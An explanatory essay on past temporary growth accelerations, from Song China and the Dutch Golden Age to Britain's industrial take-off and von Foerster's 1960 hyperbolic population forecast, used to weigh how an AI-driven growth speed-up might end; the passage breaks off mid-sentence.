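# Temporary accelerations in economic growth: past cases and the prospect of one from AI

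## How growth speeds up and the ways a speed-up can end

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of that production, adjusted for inflation. Growth in a rich country can be very steady. US GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, and Charles Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), puts the average growth rate at about 2% a year. Growth has varied much more over longer periods. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, income per person grew by about 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820 and by almost 2% a year in the twentieth century. Individual countries have also had decades of far faster growth that later slowed.

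Published figures for how much artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up growth vary widely. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, expects AI's boost to annual US productivity growth to peak at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032. A working paper from the Anthropic Institute, by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), includes an extreme scenario (an illustration, not a forecast) in which GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

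### The arithmetic of acceleration

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows by 10% a year doubles in a little over seven. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. It is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a power law and would reach infinity at a finite date if it never stopped.

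One equation covers most of the cases that matter:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the size of whatever is growing (output, population, the stock of ideas, the ability of an AI system), dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent p sets how strongly current size affects further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is 1, A drops out and the rate is constant. As A grows, the rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. Each case in the table starts at 2% a year.

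| p | Kind of growth | First three doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear, the same amount every year | 50, 100, 200 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic, slower than exponential | 41, 59, 83 |
| 1 | Exponential | 35, 35, 35 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 25, 12.5, 6.25 |

With p = 2 the growth rate is proportional to size. After 25 years A has doubled and grows at 4% a year; 12.5 years later it has doubled again and grows at 8%. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … adds up to 50, so A reaches infinity in year 50. Most of the drama comes very late. In year 40 the growth rate is still only 10%, and it passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth in writing on AI, in year 47. A smaller exponent puts the date off: from the same 2% start, infinity arrives after 100 years if p is 1.5 and after 500 if p is 1.1. (A power law is only one possible form of feedback. The philosopher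 Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that others give super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity at any date.)

Ideas are the usual explanation for how p could rise above 1 in a real economy. David Roodman gives a toy example in a 2020 essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, much as adding a second copy of the whole economy would. Doubling technology, which every worker and factory can use at once, doubles output again, so it rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation, four times as much reinvestment raises each input from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology were frozen, output would go 1,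 2, 4, 8, which is plain exponential growth.

Economists describe this as a feedback through ideas, in which more ideas allow more output, and more output supports more people looking for ideas. But new ideas may get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, which would lower p. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

### Why the infinity never arrives

Ord is not sure that anyone who works on such models believes they hold all the way to infinity. Modellers typically expect the equation to stop fitting before then. Robert Solow, whose model of steady growth is standard in textbooks, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Roodman repeats the joke in his Open Philanthropy essay. He also cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat a point where a formula runs to infinity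 as a warning that the system is about to start behaving differently, as matter does in a phase transition.

Delays limit how far growth can accelerate. New methods take time to spread, and an economy that advances in finite steps can reach very large numbers (Roodman's toy economy would be at 1,764 after a third generation) but never infinity. A speed-up can also end because the economy depletes its resources. Roodman ran a version of his model in which the growing economy uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them. Output rose rapidly, the resources plunged, and output fell with them. He hopes that this is unrealistic, and the model leaves out the ways people would respond to shortage. Still, it weakens the objection that any growth model that predicts infinity must be worthless, because the same feedback can produce acceleration and then a crash.

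The growth law can't be used to predict when a speed-up will end. It is compatible with a constraint that takes effect when growth reaches 4% and with one that takes effect at 400%, and the years before either would look alike.

### Three endings

After a speed-up, growth can return to roughly its old rate. It can also settle at a higher rate, so that the economy keeps growing exponentially but the growth rate stops rising. Or it can fall below the old rate, with results ranging from slightly slower growth to a shrinking economy.

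Suppose an economy that normally grows at 2% a year grows at 10% for ten years and then returns to 2%. At the end of the burst it is 2.59 times its starting size, compared with 1.22 times without the burst, so it is about 2.1 times as large as it would have been. It stays 2.1 times as large because its later growth rate is the same as if the burst had never happened. It also reaches every later level of income about 38 years early.

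Economists call a one-time gain like this a level effect, and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect. The next table shows the results of the same ten-year burst under each ending, with 4% and 1% as arbitrary examples of a higher and a lower growth rate. Each entry is the economy's size as a multiple of what it would have been with constant 2% growth.

| Growth after the burst | When the burst ends | 50 years later | 100 years later |
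|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 2% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Settles at 4% | 2.1 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| Falls to 1% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

If growth falls to 1% after a decade at 10%, the economy loses the whole gain within 80 years and then becomes poorer than if the burst had never happened. But a one-time rise in the level of income can still be worth more over a lifetime than a permanent rise in the growth rate. Without a burst, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% would take nearly 80 years to produce the same gain as ten years at 10%.

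How an acceleration ends depends on what stops it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes how productivity growth rose while people were adopting the light bulb and fell back to its old rate once the market was full, leaving output per hour permanently higher. Arnon projects much the same for generative AI. He multiplies the share of GDP that AI will affect (just under 10%, rising to around 15%) by the expected cost savings, and spreads the result over an adoption curve based on earlier digital technologies. In his projection, AI raises GDP by 1.5% in 2035 and 3.7% in 2075. Once adoption saturates, growth returns to trend, except that it stays just under 0.04 percentage points a year higher because the industries most exposed to AI already have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy. This return to trend is close to an assumption,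 however, because the calculation leaves out any effect of AI on innovation, which is the most plausible route to a lasting change in the growth rate.

How a speed-up ends depends on what limits it. If each round of a feedback loop needs some minimum time, the growth rate has a maximum, and growth can settle into a faster exponential. If there is a ceiling on the level of A, growth must eventually drop to zero. Ord finds it plausible that AI capability will meet both limits in turn, with slow exponential growth giving way to a super-exponential stretch, then a faster exponential, and finally a plateau. The same speed-up could therefore be classified as ending in faster exponential growth or in a plateau, depending on when it is assessed.

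Level effects and growth effects are also harder to tell apart in data than by definition. The economist John Cochrane (2015) makes this point in *Smith meet Jones* with a model in which researchers produce ideas according to the growth law and k is proportional to their number. If p is exactly 1, doubling the share of people in research permanently doubles the growth rate. But growth should then rise with population too, so the increase from 2 billion people in 1927 to 7 billion should have raised growth per person from 2% a year to 7%, and no such rise occurred. Charles Jones fixed this by setting p below 1. In the simplest version, growth then settles at n/(1 − p), where n is the population growth rate, and extra research effort has only a level effect.

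That level effect can influence growth for a very long time. Suppose the long-run rate is 2% and a doubling of research effort lifts growth to 4%. If p is 0.5 (with population growing at 1%), growth falls back to 3% after about 40 years. If p is 0.9 (with population growing at 0.2%), the same fall takes about 200 years, and the speed-up would be hard to distinguish from a permanent change using a century of data. Other level effects end quickly. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Growth Models*, estimated that a permanent rise in the investment rate affects growth for only eight to ten years.

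### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task or input that output depends on and that improves more slowly than the rest. Suppose a firm needs 50 hours of design, 50 hours of testing and a one-hour approval meeting for each new product. Software that makes design ten times faster cuts the total from 101 hours to 56. Making design a hundred times faster cuts it only to 51.5, because nearly all the remaining time is testing. If the firm then speeds up testing a hundredfold, the total drops to two hours, and the meeting takes up half of that, compared with about 1% of the original total.

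Whole economies have the same problem. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Timothy Taylor compares it to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles an hour but other parts limit the top speed. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so even making all of it free would give only a limited boost. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because people still have to do other work, such as deciding which hypothesis to test.

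*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the strict form of the idea, in which every task is essential and total output can be no larger than the scarcest task allows, even if the output of every other task is infinite. Growth then comes mostly from automating one task after another. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had frozen in 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual pace, 87% of the later growth in US private-sector productivity would not have happened. The figure is rough because they identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. The constraint lasts only as long as some weak link remains. In their most extreme simulation, growth explodes once machines have taken over the last one.

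Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes "growth spurts" in AI development, in which AI speeds up one necessary part of training a model. Progress accelerates, then stalls when the part AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the cost, unless AI begins to speed up that part too. A spurt can also stall because the improving part is near a natural limit.

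### Whose growth, and growth of what

The technological frontier is the set of richest countries at a given time, often represented by the United States. Growth there has to come largely from new ideas and methods. Poorer countries can grow far faster by adopting methods already in use elsewhere, which is called catch-up growth. Cochrane gives China's GDP per person as $955 in 2000 and $7,594 in 2014, though these are current dollars, so inflation and a stronger currency account for part of the rise. He calls this a pure level effect that can continue for decades, since China's GDP per person in 2014 was still only 15% of the US level.

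The size of the income gap limits how long catch-up growth can last. A country at 15% of the frontier's income that grows at 8% a year, while the frontier grows at 2%, catches up in about 33 years and then has nothing left to copy. A speed-up at the frontier has no such visible limit, so the length of catch-up booms is weak evidence about how long a boom from new technology would last.

The other distinction is between total output and output per person. Output per person is the usual measure of living standards, and Wynne and Derr use it for their scenarios of AI's effects to 2050 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. The growth rate of total output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. In *The Reality of Economic Growth*, DeLong puts world population growth in the nineteenth century at 0.6% a year and growth in output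 per person at roughly 1%, so population growth accounted for more than a third of the growth in world output. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In the figures Jones reports for the West, growth in income per person rose from 1.24% a year in the eighty years before 1900 to 1.94% afterwards, while population growth slowed from 1.01% to 0.76%. Growth in total output may therefore slow because of fewer births, even if technical progress has not slowed.

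## Brief flowerings before 1800 and the industrial speed-up

Before about 1800, an economy could grow for a century without making its people any richer, because the extra output mostly went to feeding a larger population. Thomas Malthus described the mechanism in 1798. When incomes rise, people marry earlier and fewer of them die young, so the population grows. Because the amount of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls until the population stops growing.

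### How population growth absorbed higher incomes

A short equation captures the part of the mechanism that concerns land:

W = cA/L^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, L is the number of workers, and c is a constant that includes the fixed supply of land. The exponent α sets how steeply wages fall as more people share the land. Suppose α is 0.5 and a new crop doubles productivity. Wages double at first. The population then grows until wages are back where they started, which happens when it has quadrupled, since the square root of four is two. Total output also ends up four times as large. The new crop has a permanent level effect on total output and no lasting effect on income per person.

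The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, set off the same process in the opposite direction. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) plots English wages against population for every decade from 1250 to 1860. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

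But the adjustment was slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, wages and population took between 116 and 354 years to get halfway back to normal. The lower figure allows for changes in how many days a year people worked. Even at the faster speed, a country whose income had doubled would still be 41% above its old income after 116 years and 19% above it after 232.

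Incomes in a Malthusian economy can also stay above their old level for as long as productivity keeps rising. In the same model, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages. Wages then stay at that level, because the population grows fast enough to cancel any further gain. If productivity stops growing, wages fall back over several centuries.

### Golden ages that faded

In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the sociologist Jack Goldstone called a burst of premodern growth an "efflorescence". He wanted a category between Malthusian stagnation and modern growth, since many societies had periods that fit neither. His examples in *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021) include Athens under Pericles, Rome in the second century, Song China, the Caliphate of Baghdad, Renaissance Italy and the Dutch Golden Age.

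In his account, an efflorescence starts with a cluster of improvements in farming, transport, energy or government. Trade expands, and income and population rise together for a few decades. Once the new methods have spread through the economy, large gains stop, and population growth uses up any further increases in output. Growth returns to its old rate, but societies usually keep the techniques and capital they have built up, so income can stay at its new, higher level for generations unless war or plague destroys the gains.

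In Goldstone's account, growth slowed because the gains from new methods ran out and because population grew. If the English estimates apply to other countries, population responded too slowly to cancel a rapid rise in income within fifty years. A boom that ended within that time probably did so mainly because productivity stopped improving.

China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) is one of the best-known cases. In the eleventh century, ironmasters smelted with coke, kilns exported porcelain in large quantities, and farmers took up Champa rice, a quick-ripening variety that allowed rapid population growth in the south. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate that total output grew by 0.78% a year from the 980s to the 1120s, enough to triple the economy. But population grew by 0.87% a year while farmland grew by only 0.72%, and output per person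 fell by about 12% over the period.

The average obscures an earlier peak in output per person. Broadberry and Zhai's appendix includes one series for China's capital stock that moves with output and another that moves with population. Dividing the first by the second gives output per person for each decade. It rose by about 23% between 980 and 1020, or 0.5% a year, while population grew by a third. Then it fell for a hundred years. Living standards therefore rose for about four decades, while total output grew for more than a century. Growth in total output had almost stopped by the 1110s, before Jurchen invaders took northern China in 1127. By the 1400s, after the Mongol conquest as well, total output was about 40% below its level in the 1120s.

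These estimates are uncertain. Van Zanden and Bolt (2021) point out in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* that almost 75% of the GDP in the Chinese series' base year, 1840, is based on grain output. The series gives iron, salt and copper tiny weights, uses population as a proxy for textiles and building, and keeps the same weights from 980 to 1850. Such a series would miss most of a boom in iron or porcelain, so Song income per person may have risen by more than 23%. The Song peak looks more secure. Solar argues in *China's GDP* that the original series contained an implausible estimate of government spending. His correction lowers income per person by up to a third, mainly during the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), but leaves the Song peak in place.

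Productivity in China then showed no significant growth for about five centuries. Broadberry and Zhai cite the economist Justin Lin, who argues that Chinese invention came from the experience of farmers and craftsmen and never moved on to systematic experiment. If he is right, each improvement was a chance discovery that did little to make the next one more likely.

Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic, had a faster boom and better records. Fishermen adopted a factory ship on which crews gutted, salted and barrelled herring at sea. Shipbuilders developed the fluitschip, a cargo ship with a tube-like hull that carried more goods through shallow water. Windmills drained land, and farmers moved from grain into meat and dairy while merchants imported grain from the Baltic. According to Goldstone, output per person rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, while population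 rose by 37%. Broadberry and Zhai calculate that output per person grew by 0.87% a year from the 1540s to the 1620s, and attribute nearly all of this growth to total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets per unit of combined inputs.

The two accounts use the same reconstruction of Dutch GDP but date the end of the boom differently. Goldstone puts the peak in output per person in the 1590s. Broadberry and Zhai's growth rates imply that it doubled by the 1620s and then fell 29% by the 1660s. Either way, the boom lasted between fifty and eighty years. Total output stopped growing in the 1640s, and output per person in 1800–07 was only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s.

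This was partly because the largest change, the shift to services, could happen only once. Services rose from 48% of Holland's output in the 1540s to 65% in the 1560s, and the share barely changed for the next two centuries. Foreign competition also reduced the Dutch lead. Britain and France used trade restrictions and wars to take business from Dutch merchants, and between 1670 and 1780 the carrying capacity of the Dutch merchant fleet shrank by a fifth while Britain's nearly quadrupled.

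The table sets these two cases beside Britain after the Black Death, using Broadberry and Zhai's figures. All are percentages per year.

| Boom | Total output | Population | Output per person | Output per person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 980s–1120s | 0.78 | 0.87 | −0.09 | 0.02 (to the 1400s) |
| Britain, 1340s–1400s | −0.73 | −1.28 | 0.54 | −0.08 (to the 1450s) |
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | 1.92 | 1.05 | 0.87 | −0.86 (to the 1660s) |

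Britain's income per person rose largely because its population fell, and its total output shrank. Only Holland had fast growth in both population and income per person, and even in its best decades it grew more slowly than a rich country does in an ordinary decade today.

Van Zanden and Bolt reject the idea that Holland's economy boomed and then faded. When they fit a trend to every year from 1348 to 1807, they find steady growth of about 0.2% a year with no statistically significant breaks, and they accuse Goldstone of choosing the peaks and troughs that suit him. They are right that the series is noisy, since it shows output per person rising by 24.2% in 1547 alone. But that much noise also makes real breaks hard to detect, and a line fitted through a few bursts separated by plateaus would slope upwards too. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2012), who built the series, call its growth "highly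 unstable" in *Persistent but not consistent*. Under either interpretation, growth of nearly 0.9% a year did not last.

### Britain from 1600 to the railway age

Broadberry and Zhai argue that northwestern Europe pulled ahead of other regions mainly because its economies shrank less often and less severely. They grew no faster in good periods than before. Italy lost its income gains from after the Black Death as its population recovered, whereas Britain and Holland kept theirs and later grew from a higher base. The next table shows Britain's growth from then on. The rates up to the 1860s are Broadberry and Zhai's and measure GDP per person. Those after 1870 measure output per hour worked and are calculated from productivity levels in Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998).

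| Period | Growth per year (%) | Growth per decade (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1450s–1640s | −0.03 | −0.3 |
| 1640s–1690s | 0.88 | 9.2 |
| 1690s–1830s | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| 1830s–1860s | 1.11 | 11.7 |
| 1870–1890 (per hour) | 1.44 | 15.3 |
| 1890–1913 (per hour) | 1.04 | 10.9 |

Goldstone makes a good case that England's burst of growth after the 1640s was one more efflorescence rather than the start of modern growth. English merchants had begun to export "new draperies", lighter cloths that blended wool with other fibres, and industrial output per person rose by 73% between 1650 and 1700. It rose by only 8.6% in the next half-century. The population also shrank slightly during the boom. Goldstone calculates that if it had instead grown at its earlier rate of about 0.6% a year, GDP per person would hardly have risen.

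On the traditional view, growth took off suddenly with the Industrial Revolution around 1800. In the 1980s the economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth in that period. Because the level of income in the nineteenth century is fairly well known, slower growth during the Industrial Revolution means that Britain was richer in 1770 than previously thought, and had grown more before then. For example, if income stood at 100 in 1830, it would have been 55 in 1770 with growth of 1% a year, but 74 with growth of 0.5%.

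Later work mostly supports the slow growth path. Goldstone reports that Crafts and Terence Mills, using newer national accounts, found trend growth in GDP per person of 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.74% from then to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and more than 1% only after that. The steam engine, spinning machines and coke-smelted iron all arrived during the slow period from 1707 to 1822.

Even that path may be too fast for the late eighteenth century. In national accounts published in 2015, Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors estimate that GDP per person grew by 0.39% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s. This estimate depends on a large increase in farm output, which Goldstone doubts. The accounts imply that the average person in England and Wales had 83.9 pounds of meat a year in the 1800s, slightly more than China's consumption of beef and pork per person in 2018. Other estimates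 show farm output per person falling by 25% to 35% over the same period, and records of soldiers and prisoners show that people born towards the end of the century grew up shorter than those born earlier. If farm output per person fell by 25%, GDP per person grew by only 0.20% a year. The evidence from heights and food consumption makes this lower figure more believable.

### When productivity growth began

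Bouscasse and colleagues avoid the disputes over meat and grain by using only wages and population for most of their period. They treat the Black Death as a natural experiment. It cut the number of workers for reasons unrelated to technology, so they use the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s to estimate how strongly wages respond to a shortage of labour. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages. Each 1% fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 0.7%. They use this relationship to calculate what the wage in any decade would have been, given the population, if productivity had not changed. They measure productivity growth by the lasting gap between this wage and the actual one.

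They find no productivity growth before 1600, then about 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is uncertain. Their simplest model gives only a 73% probability that growth began before 1680, although their fuller models also favour 1600. The method also assumes that wages reflected what workers added to output. If employers held wages down by a constant proportion, the results would not change, but if their power over wages gradually weakened, the effect would look like productivity growth.

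The estimate of productivity growth in the nineteenth century depends heavily on the model. The simplest version, with only land and labour, gives 19% a decade after 1810. Including capital lowers this to 16%, and allowing land to become less important to production after 1760 lowers it to 5%. Bouscasse and colleagues infer land's declining importance from rents, which rose only modestly while the amounts of labour and capital soared. The same two changes to the model lower the estimate for 1600–1800 much less, from 4% to 3% and then to 2%.

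So whether productivity accelerated sharply or mildly depends partly on the accounting method. Output sped up in either case, and the more detailed model helps to explain why. Before steam power, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which needed land, so the supply of land limited output. By 1850, England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy as in 1700, and coal supplied 92% of it. A 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but only by 0.29% in 1860, so a growing population depressed wages far less than it once had.

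This change probably decided how the speed-up ended. If land had stayed as important as it was before 1760, productivity growth of 3% a decade would have given Britain a long golden age in which wages roughly doubled and then stopped rising. Even 6% a decade would have raised wages only about fourfold. With land's importance at its 1860 level, 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages by a factor of 19, even if births had continued to respond to income as before (they stopped doing so later in the century). By 1860 the economy was moving towards a wage more than five times the actual one.

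Goldstone offers a different explanation, that British growth did not fade because Britain combined fossil-fuel engines with experimental science and a large class of craftsmen who understood mechanics. This combination kept producing new improvements, whereas earlier golden ages had each used up one cluster of them. The two explanations fit together. Coal removed the limit set by land, but without further invention the economy would still have levelled off once everyone had adopted the first steam engines.

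### Why the acceleration was gradual

Machines spun far faster than people could by hand, but economic growth stayed below half a percent a year for decades after they arrived. This was mostly because the fast-growing part of the economy was small, and an economy's growth rate is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by size.

In a hypothetical economy with a constant population, modern industry makes up 10% of output and grows by 3% a year, while everything else grows by 0.3%.

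| Year | Modern industry's share of output (%) | Growth of the whole economy (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 30 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 61 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 86 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 96 | 2.9 |

The growth rate of the whole economy rises almost fivefold, though each part grows at a constant rate. The acceleration is strongest when the two parts are similar in size, and it fades as modern industry approaches 100% of output. After that the economy grows exponentially at 3% a year. Someone who saw only the first hundred years might fit a super-exponential curve to them and expect the growth rate to keep rising without limit.

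In Britain, industry and services grew by nearly 1.5% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, faster than in any earlier period of English history. If farming grew by 0.24% a year, which is Goldstone's revised figure, the whole economy grew by about 1%, barely faster than the population. Agriculture's share of the English labour force had already fallen from 58% in 1500 to 39% in 1700, and it reached 32% in 1800.

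The example makes the strong assumption that people will keep buying whatever the fast sector makes, and it measures output at fixed prices. In reality, cloth becomes cheaper as machines improve. If people kept spending the same fractions of their income on cloth and food, the fast sector's share of the economy would never rise, and growth would stay at about 0.6% a year. Foreign trade helped Britain get around this problem. Britain was a net importer of grain from the early 1790s, so it could exchange manufactured goods for food that its own farms could not supply.

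### Hansen and Prescott's switch of methods

The macroeconomists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott built a model in which an economy moves from one steady growth rate to another without any change in preferences, policy or the pace of invention. Producers can make the same good in two ways. The "Malthus" method, representing family farms, uses land, labour and capital. The "Solow" method, representing factories and named after Robert Solow's growth model, uses only labour and capital. Both methods improve at constant rates from the start.

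At first nobody uses the factory method because it would lose money. Population growth absorbs every improvement in farming, so wages and the return on capital stay constant. But the factory method keeps improving even while nobody uses it. Suppose that, at current wages and returns, a factory would have to spend £4 to produce goods worth £1. If the method improves by 0.5% a year, the factory breaks even after 278 years. Because wages don't rise in the meantime, any positive rate of improvement eventually makes the factory profitable. The industrial revolution is therefore inevitable in this model, and no special event has to trigger it.

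Labour and capital then move gradually into factories. Factory output does not depend on land, so a larger population no longer has to mean lower wages. In the long run, income per person grows at a constant rate set by how fast factory methods improve. If they improve by 0.5% a year and capital receives 40% of factory income, that rate is about 0.8% a year. It is higher than 0.5% because rising output also pays for more capital per worker. Growth in income per person has therefore risen from zero to about 0.8% a year with no change in the underlying pace of invention.

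Several facts fit the model. English real wages in 1264 were about the same as their average for 1750–1800, but after 1800 they rose along with population. Land also became less important. US farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9% in 1990. The large role that Bouscasse and colleagues give to land's decline is also consistent with the model.

The evidence on timing fits the model less well. The model requires farming to have been improving all along, but Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, though their margin of error allows for 0.4% a decade, which might be enough. The model also assumes that both methods produce the same good, so factories can take over completely. Hansen and Prescott note that in a similar model by John Laitner, where the two sectors make different goods, the modern sector comes to dominate only under additional assumptions about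 what people buy. Because Hansen and Prescott choose the rate of factory improvement, their model shows how growth can settle at a higher rate but can't explain why that rate should be 1% rather than 5%. The model also doesn't rule out a later switch to an even faster method, and the economist Robin Hanson has interpreted all of human history as a series of such switches.

### Whether growth kept accelerating to 1914

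Hansen and Prescott describe British productivity as growing at a steady rate after 1800. In the data they print, which come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, output per hour grew by only 0.03% a year between 1700 and 1780 and by 0.9% a year between 1780 and 1820. Newer accounts show a much less abrupt take-off, so these figures probably exaggerate how sudden the change was.

British output per hour grew by 1.2% a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.4% from 1870 to 1890, 1.0% from 1890 to 1913, and 1.5% between the First World War and the Great Depression. Growth therefore kept accelerating after the main switch, but only slightly, and the rise was over by about 1890. It averaged 1.2% a year from 1820 to 1929. If growth had followed a hyperbolic path from 1.2% in 1820, it would have been several times faster a century later. Britain's record is much closer to the two-sector example, in which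 growth rises for a few generations and then flattens out.

But Britain is only one country, and by 1914 it had lost its lead in productivity to the United States. Charles Jones's figures show that income per person in the West as a whole grew faster after 1900 than in the eighty years before, and US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Growth in British output per hour also rose again, to 2.3% a year between 1938 and 1960 and 2.9% between 1960 and 1989. After the industrial speed-up, growth settled at a higher rate, which held for about a century before rising again.

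## World population growth that accelerated until the 1960s

World population is the clearest case of a super-exponential trend that stopped. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the first billion people to about 1800, the second to 1927, the fourth to 1974 and the eighth to 2022. The first doubling took about 127 years and the second took 47. On a hyperbolic path each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the third should have taken less than 25 years, but it took 48.

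### An equation with an end date

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists usually described a growing population, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, with an S-shaped curve. As the flies multiply, they compete for food, and growth slows to zero. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against natural hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

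They let the growth rate depend on population raised to some power, and used past data to find the power. After discarding estimates that seemed to copy one another, they had 24 figures for world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The power of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. This is the case p = 2 in the general growth law dA/dt = kA^p. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

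At t = 2026.87 the denominator is zero and N is infinite. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, too wide to identify an exact day. The decimal 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025) calls the choice of day a joke in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

The rest of the paper was half serious. It calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years from the evidence available in her time, and Napoleon to within 30. Because technology had always kept up with the need for food, the paper expected people to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which might work by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

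### Ahead of schedule for thirty years

The next table compares the equation with what happened. The actual figures for 1960 and 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). The 2025 figure is a United Nations estimate reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), and the 2020 figure is calculated back from that estimate using growth of 0.9% a year.

| Middle of year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Equation's growth rate (% a year) | Actual growth rate (% a year) |
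|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 (1980s average) |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5 | just under 1 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72 | 0.8 |

The forecast was very accurate for a generation. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), says it was more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

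By then the acceleration was already over. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Population itself fell behind the curve only around 1993, the date in IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). (The mathematician Brad Willms has it still ahead in 1994, but the two lines were so close by then that a small revision to the data moves the crossing.)

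The thirty-year lag arose because the population in 1960 was already 7% larger than the equation predicted and was growing faster than predicted. The gap widened to about 12% by 1970. Growth fell below the equation's rate during the 1970s, and the gap then took two decades to close. Someone who checked only the size of the population would have thought the trend still held in 1990, although the break was visible in the growth rate much earlier.

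### The date passes

Several publications marked the date in the autumn of 2026, and the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna scheduled a "doomsday conference" for that day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

In an essay for *Science* that October, Birchenall argued more broadly that the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing stage of history as a universal law. He writes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. That forecast would have failed because the acceleration stopped for more than a thousand years before resuming. By Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, then slowed, and did not grow that fast again until after 1000 CE.

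Birchenall applies the same caution to people who now fear depopulation. As a parody of the 1960 paper, he extended Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole planet and announced that it would be empty on 5 May 3108, although at that steady rate about two million people would still be alive then. He also says, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, that current progress in artificial intelligence may be real and important without being on a course towards endless acceleration. This is a fair warning against extrapolating curves, but it gives no reason to expect any particular trend to stop, which would require knowing what was driving the trend.

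Victor Yakovenko, a physicist, responded to the failed forecast by repairing the formula. Using data up to 2023, he finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000, heading for infinity in 2030. To avoid the infinity he borrows a device from quantum physics:

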